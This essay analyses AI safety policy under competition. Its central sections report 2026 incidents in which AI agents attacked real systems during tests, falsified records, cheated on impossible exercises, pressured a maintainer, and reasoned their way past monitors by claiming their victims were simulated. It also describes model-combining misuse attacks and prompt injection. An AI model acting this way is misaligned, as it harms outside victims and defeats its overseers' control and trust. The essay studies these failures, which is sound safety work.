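An attacker can get more help from two models together than from either alone. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) split harmful tasks into parts. They gave the difficult but innocent-looking parts to a capable model with safeguards, and the easy but suspicious-looking parts to a weaker model that rarely refused.

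In one experiment, Jones and colleagues used AI models to produce computer code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded in 43 per cent of 300 cases, while neither managed more than about 3 per cent alone. Another AI model, GPT-4, judged the results, because hiring security experts to assess thousands of pieces of code would have cost too much.

All of these models are now very old. The benefit of combining them also varied widely when the weaker model could already do some of the work. Adding Claude 3 Opus raised the success rate from 24 to 50 per cent for Mistral 7B, but only from 25 to 31 per cent for Mixtral 8x7B. It is therefore hard to guess how much the far stronger open models of late 2026 would gain from being combined with another model.

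Williams and colleagues cite this experiment as a reason for a company to keep its safeguards even when a competitor's unguarded model exists, since attackers might benefit from having both models. However, Jones and colleagues kept the safeguards on their capable model throughout, so they did not test two unguarded models. The capable model still helped because it received only the innocent-looking parts of each task. The experiment therefore suggests that a company's model can add to the danger when an unguarded one already exists, and that training the model to refuse harmful requests won't fully prevent this.

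Developers can also combine models during training through distillation, in which a developer trains its model on another model's answers. In the Freeman Spogli Institute's 2026 podcast *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, says that Chinese developers often copy American models' capabilities in this way without copying their safeguards. Her counterpart at Anthropic, Tarun Chhabra, estimated in the same discussion that American companies were six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones, and that the lead could be about 18 months without distillation.

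Baker and Chhabra work for companies that compete with the Chinese developers, so neither is neutral, and Baker thinks China would have very capable models even without distillation. But if Chhabra is even roughly right, other developers can use a carefully guarded model to help build the unguarded one that attackers switch to. A company could then keep its misuse safeguards useful for longer by preventing others from copying its model.

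### How long does a safeguard's advantage last?

A safeguard on a new model is most useful until an unguarded model is as capable. Researchers estimate how long that takes by finding an earlier closed model that performed about as well as a new open-weight one and counting the months between their releases.

AISI compared models on 70 short hacking tasks. The tasks ranged from ones a person with some technical background could do to ones that require an expert, and each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. V4-Pro matched a model released five months earlier.

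AISI also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. Overall, AISI put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. It considers the simulated attack weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer simulations. The simulated networks also lacked active defenders, so the results show how the models compare with each other but don't measure how often they would succeed against a well-protected company.

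By October 2026, GLM-5.3 led the open models on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. It scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. This lag is at the upper end of AISI's range, but the two groups used different tests and models, so the higher figure does not show that the gap has widened.

The lag on tests of general ability seems to be shorter. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had been four months behind on average since January. The average gap was 8 points on its index of general ability, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated the average lag at around three months.

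These estimates depend on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. This may be because developers of open models train them, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the public tests. Attackers need a model that works on real targets, so the private tests may be the better guide to how long safeguards remain useful.

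A small lag can also mean a large difference in ability if the best closed models have just improved sharply. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it was released, but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a month, with the success rates from the earlier example, and an equally capable model without safeguards appears after six months. Until then, the safeguards prevent 40 successful attacks a month, or 240 in total. Afterwards, they prevent none if every attacker switches, or 10 a month if a quarter keep using the company's model. However, the company may have released a better model by then, and its safeguards will restrict capabilities that attackers cannot get elsewhere. A company that stays ahead will always have such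 a model, even though the safeguards on each one lose much of their value within a year.

### What safeguards still achieve

Anthropic used its lead to give defenders more time when it restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview. AISI found that this model and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, brought some of the largest increases in hacking ability since it began testing in 2023. Anthropic initially held back general release and set up Project Glasswing, which let selected defenders use the model to strengthen their systems before attackers had anything similar.

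In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argued in June that open models had made such restrictions moot. That week, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had warned that AI was making cyber threats faster and more sophisticated. Uren took this to mean that the agencies no longer thought it possible to keep the technology from malicious people.

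Judging by that summer's measurements, "moot" was too strong. The best open model for hacking matched closed models from the previous November to February, before the April jump. If the same lag of six to seven months applied to Mythos Preview, an open equivalent would appear in October or November 2026. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open models will make the same jump, so an equivalent could take longer. Uren's argument works better as a warning that restrictions are temporary. Defenders who do not use the extra months to prepare will face the same attacks later.

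If defenders use the time, the benefit can last even after every attacker has switched models. Once a software company repairs a flaw, attackers can't exploit it with any model. If repairs made during the six months reduce attackers' success rate with an equally capable unguarded model from 5 to 4 per cent, that one-percentage-point reduction remains after the rival's release.

But repairs have to reach users quickly, because attackers can learn from a published fix where the flaw was. The attacks that GLM-5.3 produced on Firefox started from published fixes. A restricted model that finds hundreds of flaws could briefly help attackers if the software's makers publish the fixes long before they deliver them to users.

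Control over access also lets a company detect attackers. It can monitor requests, ban users and improve its safeguards when someone gets round them. It can do none of this when a criminal runs an open model on his own computer. An attacker who tries the guarded model first may reveal what he is planning, and the company can warn the likely victim even if the attacker then switches to another model. But Kapoor and colleagues point out that looking for software flaws is often legitimate, so a company may struggle to tell an attacker from a security researcher. Programmes that give trusted users more access, such as Glasswing, reduce this problem because the company already knows who those users are.

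Finally, safeguards make misuse take more effort. This probably matters little to an organised group that can set up an open model and use it for months. It may matter more for people who act on impulse or have few technical skills. They are also the most likely to be in the quarter that does not switch. This protection can weaken once somebody makes an easy-to-use version of an unguarded model, as happened with fake sexual images.

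### Harms between misuse and misalignment

A person who asks a chatbot about chest pain does not want a dangerous answer and will not go looking for a model that gives one. If the answer is wrong, nobody has misused the model. The model may simply have made a mistake, which some researchers' narrower definition of misalignment excludes.

For this kind of harm, the number of users matters more than the worst model available. Suppose a company's chatbot answers 10 million health questions a month and one answer in 10,000 does serious harm, so 1,000 people are seriously harmed each month. If the company reduces the rate to one in 100,000, it prevents 900 of these cases a month, even if a rival's chatbot remains just as dangerous.

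The type of safeguard still matters. If the company improves the chatbot's health answers, its users are safer and have no reason to leave. If the chatbot instead refuses all health questions, some users will ask another chatbot, which may give worse advice. The benefit of refusing therefore depends on the alternatives, much as it does with attackers.

Requests for help with self-harm are closer to deliberate misuse, because the person wants something the safeguard withholds and could look for it elsewhere. But someone in a crisis may not search for another model the way a professional criminal would, and a chatbot that responds well can also direct them to help. A company's safeguards could therefore prevent more harm here than in cybercrime, even if unguarded models are just as easy to find.

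In other cases, the attacker does not choose the model. Someone might hide instructions in a web page so that an AI agent reading it sends him its owner's passwords. If the agent's developer has trained it to ignore such instructions, the attacker cannot get this owner's passwords by switching to a less careful company's model. He can still look for victims whose agents lack this training, so the training protects the developer's own customers more reliably than it reduces the total number of thefts.

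According to the Frontier Model Forum, safety frameworks concentrate on a narrow group of extreme risks, including biological weapons, major cyberattacks and AI systems that act against people's intentions. They mostly leave out everyday harms such as bad health advice. One reason, according to Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer, is that if-then commitments are a poor fit for risks that build up through many small incidents. He thinks companies may handle these risks better by noticing problems and reacting to them. A company can do that for its own users without waiting for its rivals.

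## Could the developers have prevented the misalignment incidents of 2026 on their own?

The argument for acting alone assumes that a developer decides whether its system runs and notices when something goes wrong. In 2026, AI agents from several companies broke into computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. Investigators have published accounts of what the agents did and how people had set up their tasks. In some cases they replayed the events under different conditions, which helps to show how much the developers controlled.

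### What the agents did

The largest incident involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. In July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent must break into a practice program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, describes what followed in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to leave each other messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face that lasted several days.

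Many of these agents had impossible exercises, because the flaw they had to use did not allow a break-in. They looked for ways to cheat instead. Within hours they could work out the flags without breaking into anything, but they wrongly believed that the scoring program would read the records of their work and disqualify them. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked, and that they recognised this was outside their tasks. Some also looked for ways to falsify their records. About 7 per cent of the records METR evaluated contained falsified passages, all small.

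METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to read more than a thousand very long records. OpenAI could also remove confidential material from their report. The numbers are therefore approximate, but outsiders have not examined any other incident of this kind in as much detail.

On 19 June, a few weeks before that attack, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending had broken into a statistics website run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent tried and failed to get private data from another Australian health agency before turning to the Medicare site. It read parts of the site's internal files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records or deleted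 anything. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also said nobody believed at that stage that it had accessed personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open.

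- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or key leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 confused a real company with the fictional target of its exercise, which had a similar name. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts, but stopped when it realised that they were real.
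- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had tried to abandon its task and found that it could not.

These cases were rare. Anthropic found the first three when it reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and they involved six of those runs.

The rate was higher in tests by UK AISI, the UK government's testing institute. Its *Incident Report* says agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. It also tried to trick other AI assistants into helping. The attack failed, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

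### Faults in the tests

Most of these incidents would have been easy to prevent by changing the test. OpenAI could have checked that its exercises had solutions and that agents could not communicate through shared software. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test network had been closed, as everyone intended. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, but it also made a setup error that left the exercise with no apparent solution, and it did not tell the agents to leave real people alone. In remarks quoted by Cyber Daily, the institute said it had not previously been clear that a model with alignment training would need such an instruction.

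There had also been warnings. Earlier in the year, a group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki site, an incident that Nolan (2026) describes in Fortune as closely parallel to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI confirmed the takeover only after Reuters reported it in September. It is unclear how much OpenAI understood about it before July, but a prompt investigation might have exposed the weakness in time. *Updates on AISI's work* shows that UK AISI had reported cheating in all its tests of hacking ability a week before it discovered its own incident.

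No rival's action triggered the agents' behavior in any of these cases, and the developers didn't need a rival's agreement to close a network connection. Competition may have contributed indirectly, since a company in a hurry may check its tests less carefully, and Amodei thinks commercial incentives can make the risks from AI worse. But checking whether a test can reach the internet takes far less time than retraining a model or delaying its release, so the fear of losing a race to China is no reason to skip the check.

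However, the developer could not always take these steps itself. An outside company, Irregular, had built the environment in which Anthropic's incidents occurred, and AISI ran its own tests. Anthropic did not control the internet connection in AISI's test and could influence how the test went only through how it had trained the model and any conditions it set for testers. Anthropic has since introduced security requirements for outside partners that test unreleased models without the usual safeguards against hacking. The assumption that a developer decides whether its system runs therefore has to include the organisations it allows to run the system.

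The Medicare breach is harder to attribute to a faulty test. The agent had an ordinary research task that involved looking things up online, so cutting off its internet access would have made the task impossible. OpenAI could have restricted which sites the agent used or how it used them, and it was running an internal agent without the safeguards its public models normally have. The website also had a security flaw that its operator could have repaired, but nobody had asked the agent to hack anything.

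Both OpenAI incidents also show that keeping a model from the public does not make it safe. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that mainly drove the attack was a research prototype the company did not intend to release.

### Faults in the models

When Anthropic announced its first three incidents on 30 July, it described them as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. Claude had repeatedly written in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, and the company took this as evidence of what the model believed. By September it had changed its mind, and it now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue and were willing to risk harm to finish a task.

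The change came partly from replaying the incidents. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original record and edited what it had seen to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model then acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it behaved much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 was easier to deter, since it attacked much less often when the record contained clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal research model had seemed the best behaved of the three because it had stopped by itself, but it continued in most of the replays.

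AISI carried out a similar experiment on its own incident. The experiment, described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), starts just before the model submitted the malicious code. By then Mythos 5 was working from a summary of its earlier steps, as agents do on long tasks. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue in a simulated environment, where it could not hurt anyone.

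Even with all 16 additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack, or prepared to, in all 25 replays. When the researchers instead stopped and asked it about the situation, it usually answered correctly that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. They then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model went ahead in 3 of 25 replays. A plain prohibition, which a tester could have written in a minute, would thus probably have prevented most such attacks. But 3 in 25 is still a high failure rate for such an explicit instruction, and people cannot list in advance everything an agent must not do.

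Järviniemi and colleagues wrote 100 simulated hacking exercises to find out whether other models would behave the same way. Each exercise had a permitted target and outsiders the model could attack instead. The researchers ran eight models through the exercises several times and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempt |
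|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

These models behaved very differently on the same exercises, even when they came from the same company, so the fault was probably not only in the tests. The way a developer builds and trains a model therefore seems to make a large difference to this danger, whatever its rivals do.

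A low figure does not always mean a well-behaved model. GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 mostly gave practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account, as their reason for not attacking. The newer Claude models and GPT-6 Astra mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. A model that holds back because of obstacles may attack once it is capable enough to overcome them, which could help explain why OpenAI's figures rise from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra. Opus 4.8's figure may also be too low, because most of its runs reached a length limit before the exercise ended.

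### Why did several companies have similar failures?

Järviniemi and colleagues also list incidents at Meta and Google in which models attacked real targets. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more cases at all the major AI companies of agents acting against people's intentions. So many failures within a few months suggest a common cause.

The incidents are clustered in time partly because of when people looked for them. Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure, and one of the cases it found dated from January. Similar incidents may have been happening unnoticed for some time.

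The tests were also similar. Developers usually turn off a model's safeguards against hacking when measuring how well it can hack, and the exercises reward it for breaking in. In the Hugging Face and AISI incidents, many or all of the agents had an exercise with no apparent legitimate solution. Anthropic admits that before its incidents it had never tested its models on an exercise that both lacked a permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real. An agent from any company is likely to cross a boundary in such an exercise if it persists until something works.

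Training could be a deeper common cause. Developers reward models for completing tasks, and Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that this may favour models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish. For example, Mythos 5 argued that the maintainer must be part of the exercise because his project contained a file of instructions for an AI assistant, although many human programmers have these files. Every such argument that the researchers judged invalid supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

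They call their evidence for this explanation relatively indirect, and Anthropic's own search only partly supports the explanation. The company found biased reasoning in its training records, but the biased reasoning did not become more common as training went on. One would expect it to have done so if the training rewarded it directly. Adding more exercises designed to teach good behaviour reduced it. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause.

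If the companies' models shared a flaw, each company would gain less by fixing only its own models, but the wide spread in the table suggests that their failures are far from completely shared. The companies can also learn from one another. For example, Anthropic now tests its models in a situation based partly on the Hugging Face attack.

Järviniemi and colleagues' paper lists no incident at a Chinese developer, but this is poor evidence that Chinese models behave better. The American cases became known because companies searched their own records, a government institute examined its tests, or journalists found out. If nobody investigated a developer's models and the victims did not notice, its incidents would go unrecorded. AISI assessed the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in July, but its comparison of how often models attack outsiders covers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's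 models. Still, the documented break-ins came from companies that the China objection presents as more careful, and those companies had many problems of their own to fix.

### Can a developer tell that its model is misaligned?

A developer can refuse to deploy a misaligned model only if it knows the model is misaligned. Developers have a worse record on detecting misalignment than on closing networks. Anthropic says its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment as severe as Mythos 5's. In April, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) had reported no confirmed sabotage in four frontier models. That result may be correct, but it is little evidence about behaviour in hacking exercises, because a test finds only the kinds of misbehaviour it looks for.

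Developers were also slow to notice incidents. The Medicare breach took place on 19 June, and OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after a review of billions of runs. The company did not tell the Australian agency concerned until 10 September. Anthropic did not discover its January incident until August, because its first search had missed some records. The Hugging Face attack went on for days, and OpenAI noticed it only well after others had contained it, according to people familiar with the investigation cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. AISI was faster. According to the institute's technical report, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, its agents' activity began on 25 July. Staff spotted unusual data transfers on 28 July and stopped them within about an hour.

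Better tests may not solve the problem, because models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. In AISI's simulated exercises, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 per cent of runs. The newer Claude models, which attacked far less, did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the newer models have really improved or behave better when they suspect that someone is checking.

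In 89 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model in the comparison, correctly wrote that the results it was getting were fabricated. This creates the opposite difficulty, since the model may have attacked more freely than it would on the real internet. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) still treats the attacks as unauthorised because they went beyond the assigned task, even in a simulation. That seems right, given how often models in the real incidents had wrongly decided that their victims were simulated. AISI tested the model before its public release, with the safeguards against hacking turned off, so tests of this kind can at least reveal a problem before a model reaches customers.

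A company can also monitor a model while it works. Anthropic checked whether its current monitors would have caught its three main incidents. Those that block dangerous actions as they happen did so reliably. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. Reading a model's reasoning works poorly when the model has reasoned its way to a false conclusion. The log of a model's actions may also be unreliable, as the falsified records in the Hugging Face case show.

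Questioning the model afterwards helped only a little. Mythos 5 gave Anthropic's researchers inconsistent answers about whether its actions might have had real consequences. It was more likely to acknowledge possible harm when they told it that no outside observer would see what it wrote.

The researchers also examined Mythos 5's internal activity, which might one day give a more direct answer. The evidence so far is weak, but it suggested that in some cases the model's statements did not match its internal state or were more confident than that state warranted.

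For now, a developer cannot be confident that a model is aligned, even if it passes its tests. The developer can still prevent many incidents by designing its systems on the assumption that the model might misbehave. AISI now says that test environments must prevent harm however the models behave. This is harder in ordinary use, where an agent that books travel or researches medical spending needs access to the outside world.

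### Was the small damage reassuring?

The incidents did little lasting damage, as far as anyone knows. Amodei accepts that the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but he argues that a group of equally misaligned but more capable agents could have caused a catastrophe. In September 2026, he worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also thinks every frontier developer should act as if the attack had happened to it.

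Others regard the incidents as ordinary security failures. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos called the Hugging Face breach "more of a containment story than an attacker story", and later drew the same lesson from Anthropic's cases in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*. He thinks the basic practices that security staff have relied on for three decades still decide the outcome. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* argues that neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's hacks would have happened without prompting, and that it is unclear whether models escape on their own. The firm made a similar point about AISI's tests in *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*, arguing that it is easy enough to set models up to attack.

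These critics are right about how to prevent a repetition, since closed networks would have stopped most of the incidents. They are less convincing about the cause. Both Constellation Research articles and McKerchar's piece appeared before the replays, in which Mythos 5 kept attacking after learning that its victim was real. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use of Claude, where nobody is asking for a cyberattack, but the Medicare agent, which came from another developer, did something similar during routine research without being prompted to hack.

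Amodei's forecast also has weaknesses. He assumes that models will become more capable but stay equally misaligned, whereas Anthropic's newer models attacked outsiders far less in AISI's exercises, at least when they may have suspected a test. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass an exercise, and it is not obvious why more capable agents with that aim would need to take over the internet. But AISI's exercises support part of his argument, because some models held back mainly when they met practical obstacles, which will hinder more capable models less. His window of 6 to 12 months runs from about March to September 2027, so it is too early to tell whether he is right.

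## Which safety commitments lapse when a rival does less?

A developer can close a test network or monitor its agents whatever its rivals do, and both measures are still useful if rivals do neither. A company that accepted this argument might relax some protections against misuse once an equally capable unguarded model existed, but it would keep its protections against misalignment. The leading companies' policies mostly do not make this distinction.

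A competitor clause is a passage in a safety framework that lets a company change its protections according to what its rivals do. Williams and colleagues, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in London, looked for these clauses in the thirteen frameworks that existed in October 2025. At least six frameworks explicitly or implicitly compared a model's risk with that of competitors' models: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The Shanghai AI Lab's framework was not one of the six, but this is little evidence of how the lab would behave under competitive pressure.

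Most of these comparisons are recent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had none in their first frameworks and added them in 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon included them in their first frameworks, published in February 2025.

### What the clauses allow

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has the most carefully limited clause. It applies when another developer has a model with "High" or "Critical" capability in one of the categories OpenAI tracks, but lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires in that category, on these conditions:

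- It has rigorously confirmed what the other developer has done.
- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It announces the change publicly.
- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework tracks three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The first two mainly concern misuse. A system that speeds up AI research could become dangerous without anyone misusing it, yet the clause covers self-improvement on the same terms. OpenAI put some abilities closer to loss of control, such as a model's ability to copy itself without help or undermine safeguards, in a separate group for further research. The clause does not apply to that group, but neither do the framework's fixed safeguard requirements.

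The condition about overall risk could largely replace an explicit line. If OpenAI loosened control over its own system, it would usually raise the total risk of a permanent loss of control, so an honest assessment would rarely allow it to use the clause for misalignment. But OpenAI makes the assessment itself and decides what "meaningfully" means.

In February 2025, Google DeepMind said that its adoption of the protocols in its safety framework might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September 2025, but still held that "certain mitigations" lose much of their social value unless the whole industry applies them. It applies this reasoning most explicitly to security against the theft of a model's weights. It may lower the security level for a model that can do little that public models with weaker security can't.

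That reasoning holds for thieves, who can steal the less protected model or download an open one. But good security also stops a misaligned model from copying itself out of the company's systems, and a rival's weak security doesn't reduce that risk. A company that relaxed its security because thieves had an easier target could lose both protections.

Meta used a stricter comparison in its February 2025 framework. A model reached the "critical" level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, meaning that the scenario would not occur without that model. Under a literal reading, if two companies' models could each help terrorists build the same weapon, neither model would be critical, because the terrorists could use the other one. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

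Meta's 2025 scenarios concerned cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, so the test did not cover loss of control. If someone extended the test to loss of control, the result would depend on how they described the scenario. For example, "a Meta model escapes and does great damage" requires a Meta model, but "an AI system escapes and does great damage" could happen without one.

To decide whether a model is dangerous, Microsoft and Amazon compare it with what is already available. Microsoft considers what the model adds to existing tools and information, including open-weight models. Amazon asks whether it helps with weapons or cyberattacks beyond what existing research and tools, such as internet search, allow. This comparison is reasonable for misuse, since a model that only repeats a textbook gives a criminal little extra help, but it has no obvious counterpart for a model that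 acts by itself.

### Is the added risk really small?

In its 2025 policy, Anthropic justified its clause by saying that if a rival had passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". OpenAI similarly reasoned that a careless developer would raise the baseline risk and so limit how much OpenAI's safeguards could reduce it. The other four companies gave no detailed reason.

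The added risk from misuse can be small if attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using both. The added risk from theft can be small if thieves only want a capable model. The added risk is not small for harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad medical advice.

The added risk of a permanent loss of control need not be small either. If a rival's risk is 10 per cent and a developer abandons precautions, raising its own risk from 1 per cent back to 5, the danger to everyone grows by a third, by the earlier calculation.

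If the rival's risk is 50 per cent, a company could call the effect of the same decision small, since raising the risk to 52 per cent is a relative increase of only 4 per cent. But those two extra chances in a hundred of permanently losing control of AI would be intolerable in any other setting. The word "small" therefore permits the most added risk when rivals are most reckless, which is also when the world is least able to withstand another careless developer.

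Even for misuse, a company would struggle to establish that its clause applies. According to Williams and colleagues, it would have to determine that the rival's model had crossed a dangerous threshold, that the rival's safeguards were weaker, and that lowering its own would not meaningfully raise the total risk. Public claims about a rival's model may exaggerate its performance, and outsiders cannot see some safeguards. If the company overestimates the model or overlooks a safeguard, it will wrongly conclude that it may relax its own. Commercial pressure also pushes the company towards that conclusion.

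Companies have trouble judging even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections without having determined whether the model needed them. Comparing a company's models with a rival's for misalignment would be even harder. Anthropic's own tests did not reveal how badly Mythos 5 would behave, so it could hardly be confident about the alignment of a rival's model, to which it would have much less access.

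Williams and colleagues add that using a competitor clause could expose a company to lawsuits. A company that recognised a danger, introduced a safeguard and later weakened it because of a competitor could not easily claim that the resulting harm was unforeseeable.

### How standards could erode

GovAI is also concerned about what happens when many companies have such clauses. Williams and colleagues describe two ways standards could fall even if every company assessed its rivals correctly.

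One risk is a sudden race to the bottom. If companies define acceptable risk by comparison with competitors, the least responsible developer sets the standard for all of them, and a single defector can prompt the others to lower their protections at about the same time. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the defector would slow this down, but it sets no minimum, so OpenAI could keep the promise with very weak safeguards if the defector had almost none.

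The other is gradual, like the "risk creep" that can build up over a series of releases. Williams and colleagues compare it to a frog that does not notice the water heating up. If five developers each have an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a permanent loss of control, the total risk is about 4.9 per cent. If each lets its own risk rise to 2 per cent, each adds less than one percentage point to the total, but together they almost double it to 9.6 per cent.

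Williams and colleagues think both outcomes are plausible without a regulator, but they do not show that either has happened. They also note some opposing incentives. A reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, and a company with high standards may already be prepared when regulation arrives. Amodei calls competition that raises safety standards a "Race to the Top". He says that when candidates choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He is an interested party and gives no figures.

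### How Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", and only in consultation with governments. One example was a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe if not stopped, where AI could help stop it. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception to cover any developer that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. If Anthropic used the exception, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

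Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its precautions kept the risk below an acceptable level. One threshold concerned AI research. According to Anthropic's account of the policy's history (2026), if a model crossed that threshold, the company would have to identify the most pressing risks from misaligned models and explain how it had reduced them. The exception to the general commitment covered every threshold, so a rival's carelessness could in principle have let Anthropic loosen its precautions against misalignment as well as misuse.

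Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and abandoned the strict general rule. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, separates plans Anthropic expects to carry out "regardless of what any other company does" from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which the company will not commit to following alone.

Anthropic also changed its reason. In 2025, it argued that it would add little to the danger if a rival was already careless. Now it argues, as Holden Karnofsky has, that a developer that paused alone could make the world less safe because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

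The table summarises the policy's four kinds of danger.

| Danger | What Anthropic plans whatever rivals do | What it recommends for all frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Maintain or strengthen its current protections, such as filters, vetted access and security controls | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
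| New chemical and biological weapons | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses, and advise policymakers on specific threats | Make the same argument for well-funded expert teams, probably with much stronger security |
| Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | Publish the systems' capabilities and tendencies, its monitoring practices and the overall risk | Make a strong argument that the systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
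| Automated research | Log and analyse critical AI development, test alignment systematically, pursue ambitious security projects and publish the findings with outside review | Make a strong argument that neither outsiders, nor employees, nor the models themselves will cause a catastrophe |

Anthropic's firmest promise is to maintain specific protections against known weapons, even though a rival's unguarded model could reduce the value of those protections. For misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, it mainly promises to report. If it had followed the argument about rivals, its firmest promise would concern misalignment.

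Whether a commitment lapses when a rival does less depends partly on its wording. Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own recommendation on misalignment but does not guarantee it, citing the technical problem that future models may be able to detect and manipulate tests. It also plans concrete alignment work once research is largely automated, including checks on whether its testing methods would find a hidden fault. It will either keep the precautions it describes in published reports or disclose noteworthy changes to them.

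A company that cannot guarantee a result can still promise specific steps, such as isolating dangerous tests, monitoring its agents and giving them no more access than they need. It could keep these commitments even if no rival made them.

### When Anthropic would delay

Anthropic may still use rivals' behaviour to justify going ahead. If it decides that the industry's absolute risk is high but justifies going ahead partly by its own smaller marginal contribution, it must publish an explanation of how its models and precautions compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

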